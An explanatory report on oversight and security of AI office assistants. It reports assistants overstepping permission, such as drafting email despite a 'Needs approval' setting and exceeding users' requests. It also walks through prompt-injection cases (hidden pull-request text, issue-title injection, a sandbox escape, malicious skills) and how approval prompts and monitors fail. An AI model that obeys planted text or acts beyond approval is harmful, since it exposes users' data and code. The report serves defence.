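People who saw the AI explanation accepted almost every answer. Because most of the answers happened to be correct, overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But these people missed more than half of the errors, while feeling about as confident as everyone else. The errors matter most for security, because an attacker's message would be one of them.

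The participants were members of the public with little at stake, and the errors came from the researchers rather than from an outsider's text. Someone like Maria, who knows her suppliers, might do better. The one-sided explanation is less of a limitation than it seems, because an attacker would also want the assistant to argue for only one side.

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people office tasks with assistants that the researchers had tampered with. In one task, a hidden note in a CV changed the assistant's ranking of job candidates. Among people who saw only a general warning at the start, 8.6% noticed something odd or were unsure, compared with 25% of those who got an alert that interrupted them when the assistant produced something suspicious. Only 2.7% correctly explained what was wrong, though the paper is unclear about whether this covers everyone or only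 those who saw the general warning. The paper also gives two different sets of group sizes, so the percentages may not be exact.

Technical experts did no better than other participants. Many people who saw warnings and still missed the attack trusted the assistant more afterward, because they took the warnings as a sign of a well-made product.

Li and colleagues' experiment had no group working without an assistant, so it can't show that assistants made people less observant. A recruiter reading the CV without an assistant wouldn't have seen the hidden note either, but the note wouldn't have changed their ranking. *Beware EviLLM* (2026), a much smaller study of programmers, had a similar result. Only 2 of its 21 participants reported anything unusual about an assistant that was inserting security flaws into their code. One of the two submitted clean code but blamed the problem on text that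 an earlier participant had left on the clipboard.

Links can raise people's trust in an AI answer even when the links don't support it. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed identical text to a representative sample of 4,927 Americans and found that people trusted it less when they thought AI had produced it. Adding links to sources raised their trust, and broken or made-up links raised it as much as valid ones. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) found that even randomly chosen citations raised trust. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less, although their doubts may have led them to check. An attacker's link in an assistant's answer may therefore both lead people to the attacker's site and make the answer look better supported.

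Scepticism may not help much. Participants in *First Impressions* (2026) saw AI summaries alongside user reviews and mostly said they preferred the reviews. But the summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked them as more influential. Maria could believe that she reads her briefings sceptically and still remember the new bank account as a fact.

### Could the assistant catch the scam instead?

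An assistant could also catch things that Maria would miss. If the software gives the model the sender's full address and the destination of every link, the model can check them each time, which few busy people do. *Enhancing Phishing Email Identification with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a phishing email that seemed to come from Facebook and looked normal at first glance. Meta's Llama 3.1 flagged a mismatch between the address and the sender's name, suspicious links and a hidden image, possibly for tracking.

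Results also depend on what people ask for, and someone who asks for a summary of an email hasn't asked the assistant to check it for malicious intent. *APOLLO* (2024) describes earlier research by Heiding and colleagues, which suggested that language models might be better than people at detecting phishing. The models caught considerably more phishing when the researchers asked them to look for malicious intent than when they asked about the email's intent in general, and the rate of false alarms did not rise.

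Attackers can also adapt. *Next-Generation Phishing* (2024) reports that detectors, including the filters of Gmail and the security company Proofpoint, caught fewer phishing emails after a language model had reworded them. In one example, Meta's assistant classed an email about a storage quota as legitimate even though it noted that the sender's address looked wrong. Today's models are far more capable than those tested, but criminals keep trying to fool them. According to The Hacker News, some have hidden passages from a newsletter or a romance novel in phishing emails to make AI filters treat the emails as harmless.

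The case for using assistants to detect scams is therefore good when someone asks them to check a message, but weaker when they only summarise it. A warning from Maria's assistant about a particular email is worth taking seriously, since checking a false alarm would take her only a few minutes. The lack of a warning is much weaker evidence that the email is safe, because the assistant may not have checked it, or the email may have contained instructions to vouch for it. Software that checks links before they open would not help Maria verify the supplier's new bank account, because no link is involved. She would have to phone the supplier on the number in the contract, not the one in the email.

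## What does a person's approval of an assistant's action cover?

Suppose Maria never phones the supplier. Her assistant prepares the payment for the oak and shows her an approval prompt with the supplier's name, the amount and an "Allow" button. The name and amount match her order, so she clicks. The money goes to the fraudster because the bank account had changed and the prompt didn't show the account. Maria agreed to pay her supplier, but the software treated her click as approval of a payment to the fraudster's account.

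An approval prompt is a safeguard only if it describes the action truthfully, including any details an outsider could have supplied, and makes the consequences clear, such as whether the bank can reverse a payment. It must also reach someone who can judge the action. The usual approver's stand-in, or whoever an assistant that sorts requests sends it to, may not be able to. Prompts must be rare enough that people keep reading them.

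### One action, a kind of action, a whole session

OpenAI's workspace agents ask for approval before write actions, such as sending, editing, posting or deleting, unless the builder changes the setting. Depending on the application, the builder can choose "Never ask" or set a custom rule for particular actions. Builders can publish an agent to the whole company, so an employee may be relying on a choice a colleague made months ago. The setting also doesn't make the agent ask before reading an outsider's email, which is how a planted instruction reaches it.

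Builders can add constraints too, such as allowing the agent to email only addresses at one company. The builder describes the limit in ordinary words and checks the rule that the software generates. Unlike a prompt, a constraint works when nobody is paying attention. However, it limits only the agent's requests to a connector and doesn't filter the results. If a builder blocks searches for the word "confidential", another search can still return an email containing that word.

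Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic, offers several kinds of approval in a single prompt. In an example from the documentation by Anthropic, the assistant wants to run a project's tests. The programmer can refuse, allow the command once, or allow it and stop further questions about similar commands. The programmer can also allow it and switch to auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the assistant's actions instead. If Maria's assistant offered similar choices (an invented example), they would differ like this:

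| Maria's answer | What she has seen | What the assistant can then do |
|---|---|---|
| Allow this payment | One payment | Make that payment |
| Don't ask again about this supplier | One payment | Pay later invoices in the supplier's name, including forged ones |
| Don't ask again in this session | One payment | Use any of its tools until the session ends |

When Maria approves a kind of action, she judges one example and makes a decision about invoices that nobody has written yet. The software decides how wide the category is, and it may be wider than she thinks. (A sign-in can be wider still, if it lets the assistant do whatever the account allows.)

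Many programmers choose very broad categories. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic says 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python. The two are nearly equivalent, because a Python program can do almost anything a command can.

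An approval can also last longer than the person expects, or the software may not ask for one. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June. After giving Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, access to a folder, they found no way to withdraw that access within the app, and an old session still had it when reopened. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even with its "Needs approval" setting on, and explained that it had inferred permission from their request. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operated a remote browser, opened Gmail without asking and had no permission settings for the browser.

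Someone who chooses "Needs approval" expects to make the decision, even about something as minor as an unsent draft. Michael and Roesner found that the only other settings were to always allow the action or to block it. These products change quickly, so some of the details may already be out of date.

Even a very broad approval can have limits. According to Anthropic's documentation, a rule in Claude Code that forbids an action applies in every mode, including the one that skips ordinary permission prompts. A company could therefore let an assistant work without interruption and still forbid a few actions.

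### Do people know what they are approving?

An accurate approval prompt can still leave out what a person needs to know to decide. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 user reports about agents and files. In 31 of them, the prompt gave the person too little information to decide, usually because it showed a command rather than what the command would do to their files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. In 80 of the 290 reports, the user had let the agent act without prompts.

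Even people experienced with software can be unsure what their agents are doing. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. In the survey, 73% said they fully understood what their agents did, yet 62.6% sometimes doubted that the agents were doing what they claimed to be doing. One interviewee had approved an action, and the agent did something different from what the interviewee expected.

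These people were also wary of giving agents the access an office assistant needs to be useful, such as access to email, which Maria's assistant has had from the start. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 58.9% said they would never let an agent into their email or other personal information.

People outside software have to judge similar requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 such people supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these extra actions. Twelve of 34 let the assistant read their recent bank transactions, though nobody had asked it to.

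The prompts were in plain language and there were only 18, so neither jargon nor long exposure easily explains the result. Some approvals were reasonable. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome from a human assistant. The money and accounts weren't real, so people may have been more relaxed than usual. But reading someone's bank transactions is harder to justify as a helpful extra, and an attacker can easily fool a person who approves whatever sounds helpful.

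Yan also tested whether people do better if they set rules in advance. Another group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, which postponed most decisions until the assistant was about to act. They then approved two-thirds of the extra actions they saw. Even counting the actions their "never" rules stopped, they blocked only about 40%. They felt no less in control than the people who were asked to approve every action. Yan doesn't establish why they approved more, but they may have felt that they had already dealt with the risks when they wrote the rules.

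### How quickly people stop reading

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to something they encounter repeatedly. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reports a three-week experiment on how habituation affects security decisions. The researchers asked students to install and rank apps on their own phones, but never to install an app that requested certain permissions, such as deleting their photos. After passing a quiz on these rules, the students saw about five permission warnings each weekday, roughly a third of which listed a forbidden permission.

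At the start, students refused 87% of the forbidden apps. After three weeks, those who always saw the same style of warning refused only 55%, even though participants still rated the forbidden permissions as very worrying when the experiment ended. In another group, whose warning looked different each time, refusals fell only to 76%.

The statistical model that Vance and colleagues fitted to these results shows how small losses add up. For warnings that didn't change, and leaving out the effect of rest, it is

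ln(p / (1 − p)) = 2.08 − 0.027n,

where p is the chance that a typical student refuses a forbidden app and n is the number of warnings seen so far. Each warning cuts the odds of refusal by less than 3%. But after 71 warnings, about the number a student saw in three weeks, p has fallen from 89% to 54%. A day or more without warnings roughly doubled the odds of refusal, though not by enough to stop the decline.

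An assistant that asks 60 times a day would pass 71 prompts on the second morning. The formula can't predict what would happen then, because prompts about different actions are less alike than the students' warnings, and a faster pace could increase or reduce habituation.

Other studies differ on how many people read warnings. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, found that only 17% of people paid attention to the permissions an app requested when they installed it. *Alice in Warningland*, a 2013 study of more than 25 million browser warnings, found that users ignored only a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. Browsers show these warnings when something specific suggests a threat, whereas app permission lists and most of an assistant's approval prompts appear whether or not anything is wrong.

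### What approval rates show

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to the company's August 2026 announcement of the new default. Anthropic takes the higher figure as a sign that many people click without reading. The rate alone can't prove this, because a careful reader would also approve nearly all requests if nearly all of them were harmless.

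Anthropic has better evidence from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% of those who saw it early in the session refused, compared with about 5% of those who had already seen 50 or more prompts. Fatigue probably explains part of the failure, but most testers did not refuse the command even early on.

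The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, and they may have assumed nothing bad could happen. Programmers at work might be more careful. Anthropic also used the experiment to justify a change to a product it sells. Still, the result fits what programmers say about themselves. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of using an agent.

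Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, according to Anthropic. A programmer may reject a plan because another approach would be better, so the figure doesn't measure security. But it suggests that people pay more attention to one description of a whole task than to dozens of separate commands.

### Sixty prompts a day

The following numbers are invented, but they show why careful reading is hard to sustain. Suppose an assistant asks Maria to approve 60 actions a day and she spends 10 seconds on each:

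60 × 10 seconds = 600 seconds = 10 minutes a day

Suppose also that one prompt in 2,000 is harmful:

2,000 ÷ 60 ≈ 33 working days between harmful prompts

Maria would spend about five and a half hours reading harmless prompts for each harmful one she saw. In a year of 220 working days, she would see 13,200 prompts, six or seven of them harmful. If she caught harmful prompts at the same rate as Anthropic's testers, she would stop about one a year.

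Now suppose the software handles 57 of the 60 actions itself and asks Maria only about the three that matter, which include every harmful one. She still meets a harmful action about every 33 days, but it is now one prompt in 100. She can give each prompt a full minute and spend only three minutes a day, but something has to choose which three actions to ask her about, and that is difficult.

Anthropic has given most of that job to a second model. In Claude Code's auto mode, this model checks potentially damaging actions against the user's request and blocks those that look dangerous or unauthorised. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on four of Anthropic's plans in August 2026, and from version 2.1.283 it is the default on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*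 (2026). In October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow.

In the experiment with paid testers, the automatic check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 that it missed, so requiring both approvals would have raised the total to 943. People who saw only a few difficult cases might have done better, but Anthropic didn't test that. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

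The automatic check also sometimes misjudges what an approval covers. In an earlier test on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone too far, the check let 17% through. Anthropic found that it had usually recognised the danger in these cases, but had treated something the user said or approved earlier as permission for the new action. For example, a user who asks Claude to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the code's history. Anthropic says auto mode doesn't replace careful human review of high-stakes systems, which is sound advice, though its own experiment suggests that such careful review is uncommon.

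### Who answers for a misleading prompt?

Reading an approval prompt carefully helps only if the prompt is accurate. Wiz's *GhostApproval*, published in July 2026, described a flaw in six coding assistants. In several of them, the approval prompt could misdescribe what the person was approving. Wiz, a security company that sells a product for detecting such attacks, demonstrated the problem but named no victims.

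Three of the six makers, Amazon, Google and Cursor, treated the problem as a vulnerability and released fixes in May and June. The makers of Augment and Windsurf acknowledged the reports but had announced no fix when Wiz published, which left their users potentially exposed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants*. Anthropic rejected the report as outside its threat model, the set of dangers a maker undertakes to defend its product against.

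Anthropic argued that the user had made two decisions, first to trust the folder, which Claude Code asks people to confirm before it starts work there, and then to approve the particular change. Wiz replied that consent depends on accurate information, and called consent to a misleading prompt "formally present but substantively empty".

Trusting a project folder doesn't mean approving every action inside it. Claude Code still asks about individual changes there because people can trust a project in general and object to a particular action. They can't object to an action that the prompt describes wrongly. Anthropic has a point that no assistant can prevent every harm that comes from trusting a malicious project. But it also expects its own automatic check to work out what an action does and whether the user's consent covers it. By that standard, approving a misleading prompt doesn't cover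 the action that Claude Code actually takes.

The two companies may disagree less in practice than this suggests. On 7 July Anthropic told Wiz that, after its own security review, it had added a warning for such cases in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before Wiz's report. But Wiz lists a later version, 2.1.42, as affected and says that versions from 2.1.173 warn users. Both accounts could be correct if the original warning missed some cases, but neither company explains the difference.

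So Anthropic had decided to warn people about a danger that it declined to call a vulnerability. The label still matters in practice, because Amazon's and Cursor's flaws received public catalogue numbers that a company's security staff can use to find out-of-date copies of the software. An improvement that arrives in an ordinary update is much easier to overlook.

The same division of responsibility makes sense for office assistants. The maker controls what a prompt shows, so it should be responsible for a false or incomplete description. The person who clicks should be responsible for the decision only if the prompt gave them enough information to make it. An employer who sets an agent to "Never ask", or expects staff to approve 60 actions a day, is partly responsible for the result too. Maria could have phoned her supplier, and her company may reasonably ask why she didn't. But her prompt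 left out the account number, the one detail that would have shown her the money was going to a new account.

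## What happens when an assistant sorts or reviews requests from outsiders?

Maria's assistant had to ask her before it paid the supplier. Many organisations also use the reverse arrangement, in which an assistant is the first to read what an outsider submits, such as a support ticket, a job application, a bug report or a proposed software change. The assistant may then recommend a decision, pass the request to a department or act on it.

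Outsiders who send requests usually want something, such as a refund or an interview, and they write the text that the assistant judges. In two cases from 2026, an assistant treated such text as instructions. Researchers demonstrated one on Microsoft's Azure DevOps, and the other was a real attack on the makers of Cline, a programming assistant.

### Hidden text in a code change

Companies use Azure DevOps to store code, plan work and keep internal documentation. A programmer who wants to change the code opens a pull request, which contains the proposed change and a description of it. A colleague reviews the change before it becomes part of the product. Microsoft offers a connector that lets an AI assistant work with all of this material, so the colleague can ask it to help with the review.

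On 21 July 2026 Manifold Security published a way to make such an assistant act against its user's interests, according to Secure.com's *Invisible Ink* (2026). The attacker needed access to only one of a company's projects, which a contractor might well have. Manifold's researchers put instructions in a part of the description that the Azure DevOps web page doesn't display. The connector gave the assistant the raw description, including the hidden part.

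Underhill (2026) reports in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* that the assistant followed the hidden instructions when the reviewer asked it for a review. It accessed a pipeline, an automated process for building and testing software, in a project that the attacker could not enter. It then copied confidential pages from that project's internal wiki and posted them on the attacker's pull request.

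The stolen text never went to an outside server, so a filter on links and images, like the one in Copilot, would have had nothing to block. Posting comments on pull requests is also a normal part of a reviewing assistant's job. An investigation could easily wrongly blame the reviewer. Defra's *Azure DevOps Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server*, guidance from the UK's environment department, warns that Azure DevOps logs the assistant's actions under the human user's identity, so the log would show the reviewer opening the wiki and posting its contents.

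Microsoft already had a partial defence called spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can more easily tell it from instructions. The connector marked text from pipelines and wikis but not pull request descriptions. This was a strange gap, because the person who writes the description is the one asking for approval. Marking the descriptions would make the attack harder but not impossible.

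Underhill reports no real victims. Microsoft acknowledged the report and assessed how to handle it, but Underhill's article of 22 July mentions no fix. It is unclear whether Microsoft has fixed the problem since.

Microsoft has given assistants a larger part in reviewing code. In April, Microsoft (2026) announced that the hosted version of the connector could vote on pull requests. A misled assistant with this ability might approve an attacker's change as well as leak data, though Manifold's demonstration didn't involve voting. In August, Microsoft (2026) said that companies could have Copilot review every new pull request automatically. Copilot's reviews for Azure DevOps became generally available on 20 November, as Hellem (2026) announced in *Copilot Code Reviews for Azure Repos is generally available*. Manifold's findings about the connector don't show that Copilot's reviewer has the same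 flaw. But Underhill points out that when reviews start automatically, hidden instructions may take effect without anyone asking for a review.

### The issue sorter at Cline

Cline is an open-source programming assistant whose makers report 5 million installs. Its developers work on GitHub, where anyone with an account can open an issue (a bug report or request). On 21 December 2025 they added an automatic process in which Anthropic's Claude read and sorted each new issue. The process copied the issue's title into Claude's instructions and let Claude run commands on the temporary machine where the process ran.

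The developers let the process read Cline's code and edit issues, but not change the code. However, it shared a cache, a store of downloaded components, with another process that published a test version of Cline every night. As Willison (2026) explains, both processes looked for their components under the same name. Anyone who could run commands through Claude could therefore replace the stored components with altered ones, and the nightly process would run them. The nightly process held the access tokens for publishing Cline, which also worked for ordinary releases.

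The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw in late December and tested it on a copy of the project, where Claude followed the planted instructions every time. Khan (2026) says in *Clinejection* that he reported it on 1 January and tried to reach the company on three more days without getting a proper reply. He published his findings on 9 February, and within 30 minutes Cline's developers had removed the process and begun replacing their tokens.

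They made a mistake with the token for npm, the public catalogue from which programmers install Cline's command-line version. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that they deleted the wrong token, then checked a management page that didn't list the exposed one and so showed no active tokens. On 10 February an anonymous person told Khan that they had working tokens for Cline. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied the next day that all the old tokens were invalid.

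On 17 February, someone used the forgotten token to publish version 2.3.0, which installed an AI agent called OpenClaw on users' computers without asking them. The main program was unchanged, according to the security advisory in OSV (2026), a database of software flaws. Cline released a corrected version about eight hours later.

The evidence strongly suggests that the token leaked through the issue sorter, but no published record shows the theft itself. Khan called the sorter the "most obvious path" but could not prove that the attacker used it. He had seen signs of tampering in the nightly process between 31 January and 3 February. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, later recovered a deleted issue from 28 January with planted instructions in its title. The issue's author had copied the technique from Khan's test project, which was public at the time. Bargury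 could not recover the scripts that the instructions were meant to run, and Cline's account doesn't identify the attacker.

Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, puts the number of downloads at about 4,000. Some later accounts reported this as the number of victims, as in LWN's headline *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). But one person can download a program several times, and automated build systems download it too, so nobody knows how many people received OpenClaw.

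Cline and Likhith also disagree about the harm. Cline says that OpenClaw is a legitimate program that poses no security risk, and that nobody accessed users' data. Likhith, whose employer StepSecurity sells tools for detecting such releases, says that installing OpenClaw secretly is dangerous because it can run commands, read files and stay active in the background. Likhith also cites a critical flaw in older versions of OpenClaw, though this release installed the newest version, which should have included the fix. Bargury thinks the attacker was probably a bug hunter proving a point. If so, Cline's users were lucky, because the attacker could have used the same token to deliver malware.

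Cline had two chances to prevent this. The attacker's issue appeared 27 days after Khan's first report, so a prompt response would have removed the sorter in time. Even after the theft, deleting the right token on 9 February would have stopped the release. Neither failure had much to do with AI, but Cline also accepts in its post-mortem that the sorter's design was wrong. It concludes that letting a model run commands while reading strangers' text was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", meaning the ability to type commands on the machine.

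Microsoft has described a related weakness in the Anthropic component that Cline used, in which an attacker might steer the model towards sensitive files on the machine running it. Microsoft notes that developers designed this kind of automation for predictable jobs such as running tests, and that a model that can treat ordinary language as instructions is much less predictable.

### What a submitter gains

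Both assistants were confused deputies. A submitter stands to gain any ability that the assistant has and the submitter lacks. The table also includes an invented case from Maria's company, where an assistant answers customers' complaints.

| | The submitter alone | The assistant | What the submitter gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure DevOps (demonstration) | Opens a pull request in one project | Reads every project the reviewer can open, and posts comments | Confidential pages from a closed project |
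| Cline (real attack) | Opens an issue | Runs commands and changes files that the release process will use | Access to the tokens for publishing Cline |
| Furniture complaints (invented) | Asks about their own order | Searches all customers' orders and writes replies | Other customers' names, addresses and purchases |

As with Copilot, what an attacker gains in the Azure DevOps case depends on how much the user can open, and the engineer best able to judge the code may well have the widest access.

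The risk in Cline's case is harder to see from a list of permissions. The sorter's permissions allowed little more than reading public code and editing issues. The danger was that it could also change files that a more trusted process later used. To know what an assistant can do for a stranger, a designer also has to check which processes use the files it can change.

The researchers who showed that a GitHub connector could leak private code proposed limiting each session to a single repository, a store of code and related files, according to an article on besthub.dev. A similar limit to one project would have stopped Manifold's attack, which depended on reaching a second project. It would not have protected Cline, because the sorter and the release process belonged to the same repository.

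Other precautions offer little protection against Manifold's attack. GitHub (2025) began blocking assistants from putting passwords and similar secrets into public repositories, but such a filter wouldn't recognise a confidential wiki page. Liventus' *Azure DevOps MCP Server (Safe Fork)*, a modified connector, leaves out tools for making irreversible changes. It can still read wikis, use pipelines and comment on pull requests, all of which Manifold's attack needed. A company can delete a comment containing its secrets, but by then the attacker may have read it.

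### Could reviewers read submissions first?

Asking reviewers to read a submission themselves before giving it to an assistant would not have helped in Manifold's demonstration. The reviewer would have seen an ordinary description, decided it was harmless and given the assistant text that differed from what they had read.

In Cline's case the planted instructions were in the issue's title, visible to anyone, but the sorter started as soon as the issue arrived. Bargury's timeline shows that the attacker closed the issue about five minutes later and changed its title to "user error". A developer checking the list of issues that afternoon would have seen what looked like a mistake, already withdrawn.

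Having a person read a submission first therefore works only if that person sees what the assistant will see, and sees it before the assistant acts. Software makers can remove hidden text before it reaches the assistant, or show it to the reviewer. Removing it would also remove the hidden notes that some projects use to tell contributors how to fill in a description, but an assistant can review the code without them. Makers can also have the assistant wait until a trusted person starts it, at least for submissions from strangers.

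These changes would be worth making, but they still rely heavily on the reviewer. Visible instructions can look like an ordinary request, as they did in EchoLeak. And if reviewers have to study every submission before the assistant handles it, the assistant saves them much less time. Cline removed its AI sorter instead of adding more human checks, and said that any future version would be able to read but not run commands.

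### Winning approval without hidden instructions

A submitter may not need to plant instructions. Gong, Zhang, Jahangirova and Wang tested this in an October 2026 paper, summarised in Pipeline Mag's AI-generated article *AI Code Reviewers Can Coach Attackers to Approval* (2026). Their attacker submitted code with a security hole, read the AI reviewer's comments, then revised and resubmitted the code, much as an honest programmer would, but tried to satisfy the reviewer while keeping the hole.

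The attacker succeeded 20.8% of the time when the reviewer explained its objections, compared with 11.9% when it gave only a verdict. But honest programmers need the explanations to fix their mistakes. At least one of the defences in the study caught each successful attack, but the defences cost several times as much as an ordinary review.

A person who checked the description for hidden text would find nothing wrong here. They would have to find the hole in the code themselves, which is the job they had hoped to give the assistant. The researchers didn't test Copilot, so its failure rate could be higher or lower. But GitHub now lets Copilot's approval count towards the approvals a change needs, and people can request a new review after each revision. A patient attacker could therefore use Copilot's objections to revise the change until Copilot approved it, and that approval could help get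 the flawed code into the product.

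## What does an assistant trust when it downloads a file or a skill?

Maria wants to know whether the timber supplier's new contract matches the proposal she accepted in spring. Her assistant has to open both documents and may run a small program to compare them. Maria could also give it a skill, which is a downloadable package of instructions, sometimes with code, for doing a task. A skill for checking contracts might explain which clauses to compare and how to present the differences.

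An outsider may have written any document, program or skill that the assistant downloads. A document should only inform the assistant, so instructions to the assistant don't belong in it. A program acts, but its code specifies what it does, and security companies have examined code for decades. A skill is meant to instruct the assistant, so an assistant that follows a malicious one is working as designed, and it will follow the skill again whenever Maria asks for a similar job.

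### From one document to a whole session

An attacker who plants an instruction in a document usually has to write it without knowing what is in the victim's files. ChatMate, an attack on Copilot that Rubrik published in August 2026, removed that limit. Once a user had asked about the malicious document, code that Copilot ran in its sandbox got out and connected to the researchers, who could then base each new request on Copilot's last answer. An attacker could, for example, ask what the victim was working on, learn of a planned takeover and then ask for the emails about the price.

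Lahav calls this "remote prompt execution" and acknowledges that Varonis's Reprompt attack worked similarly, since its later instructions also depended on Copilot's earlier answers. Reprompt used internet access that Microsoft had deliberately given Copilot, whereas ChatMate broke out of a sandbox that should have had no internet access.

ChatMate was a demonstration, and Lahav names no victims. The flaw behind it has a severity score of 8.8. *PT-2026-47061* (2026), from the security company Positive Technologies, reproduces a post in which the researcher says Microsoft paid a bounty of $48,000.

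A document can also influence an assistant's work after the session ends. *Microsoft Copilot's 'Word worm' still works 144 days after disclosure* (Constantin, 2026) describes how a researcher used hidden text in a Word file to make Copilot alter a report. Copilot also copied the hidden text into the finished report, where it could affect the next document in the same way. Microsoft had issued two fixes by then, but neither removed the underlying flaw. If Maria sent such a report to a colleague, the colleague would receive the outsider's instructions in a file from someone they trust.

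### A skill for comparing contracts

Copilot Cowork is a Microsoft assistant that carries out whole tasks, including drafting and sending email. It runs in a sandbox on remote servers and acts with the user's identity, according to PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026). PromptArmor, which sells monitoring of companies' AI products, has shown two ways to steal data through Cowork.

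The attack in PromptArmor's *Copilot Cowork Sandbox Bypass Gives Attackers Remote Control* starts with a job much like Maria's. A user uploads a skill found online and asks Cowork to check a contract against a proposal. Cowork runs a script that came with the skill, and the script produces a full report on the inconsistencies. The script also contacts the attacker's server, collects commands, runs them and sends back the results. The attacker could use these commands to read the user's Outlook mail, SharePoint files, chat history and data from other connected services. The attack could continue after the user clicked the stop button because background programs kept running.

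The user trusted the skill because it seemed to work, and a trial run would have strengthened that trust. Cowork treated the script as part of the task because the user had asked for the skill by name. Microsoft relied on the sandbox to keep any code from contacting untrusted servers, but the sandbox had a flaw.

PromptArmor reported the flaw on 24 June 2026, and Microsoft had fixed it by 19 August. PromptArmor describes no attack on a real victim. The fix protects users from scripts that rely on this flaw, but it doesn't help them judge whether the next skill they find online is malicious.

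An earlier attack, described in PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, needed only planted text, for example in a skill file, rather than a malicious script. Cowork could email its own user without approval, and opening such an email could leak data through an image address, as in EchoLeak. Willison (2026) explains that the data could include links for downloading OneDrive files without a further sign-in.

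PromptArmor warns that scheduled tasks increase the danger, because they run repeatedly when nobody is watching. The employer may also not know about them. Heil (2026), in *When Your AI Assistant Follows the Wrong Instructions*, imagines a finance chief who has Cowork summarise newsletters from a private Gmail account every morning without the IT department knowing.

### What auditors found in OpenClaw's store

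Criminals have published malicious skills, many of them on ClawHub. This is the public skill store for OpenClaw, the agent that the unauthorised Cline release installed. In early February 2026, a publisher needed only a text file of instructions and a week-old GitHub account, according to the security company Snyk (2026). The store had no signing or security review, and skills did not run in a sandbox by default.

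The security company Koi examined all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones. One of its researchers, Oren Yomtov, worked with an AI agent and validated every finding himself. Of the malicious skills, 335 seemed to belong to a single campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc. Most had professional-looking documentation that listed a helper program under "prerequisites". The helper was malware that could steal passwords and other private data. Many of the skills posed as cryptocurrency tools, but 17 claimed to connect an assistant to Gmail, Google Calendar and similar office services.

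By 16 February, Koi had counted 824 malicious skills among the more than 10,700 in the store. That was more than double its earlier count, but the malicious share had fallen from 12% to under 8%.

Snyk's researchers used a different method and got a much lower figure. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026) reports an automated scan of 3,984 skills, mostly from ClawHub. The scan found critical problems in 534 of them, and the researchers confirmed by hand that 76 were malicious. They didn't have time to check every flagged skill, so 76 is a minimum. In total, 1,467 skills had a security flaw of some kind, including legitimate ones whose developers had left a password in the text. The headline of Snyk's public announcement wrongly calls these 1,467 "malicious payloads".

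Later counts were higher. Antiy's *ClawHavoc* describes the same wave of attacks, and *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gives Antiy's total as 1,184. But a high count can come from very few people. Two accounts had published 81% of the 703 malicious skills that Guo and colleagues collected from ClawHub.

ClawHub was also unusually bad in its first weeks. In *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues studied 98,380 skills from two other catalogues. They searched the text and code for suspicious patterns, ran the 4,287 candidates in isolation with fake passwords as bait, and manually reviewed the 762 that behaved suspiciously. They confirmed 157 as malicious, about one in 630 of the skills studied, and the catalogues removed them all. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) reports finding 82 skills with a hidden malicious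 purpose in a scan of 134,934, though the researchers reviewed only a sample of the skills they flagged.

These audits don't show how many people the malicious skills harmed. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues saw high download counts for some of the skills, but they warn that publishers can inflate these counts. The attacks often required the user to do something too. VirusTotal (2026), a Google service that checks files with many virus scanners, points out that people are used to following set-up steps, such as pasting a command into their computer. In another case that Snyk investigated, the user rather than the agent ran the harmful code. A harmful set-up step is more convincing when an assistant relays it as a normal part of the installation.

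### Harm without malicious code

An assistant typically reads a skill's short description when a session starts, loads the full instructions when a request seems to match the description, and runs any scripts the instructions call for. A malware scanner can compare the scripts with known malicious programs or look for suspicious operations. Harmful instructions are much harder to detect, because they can look just like helpful ones.

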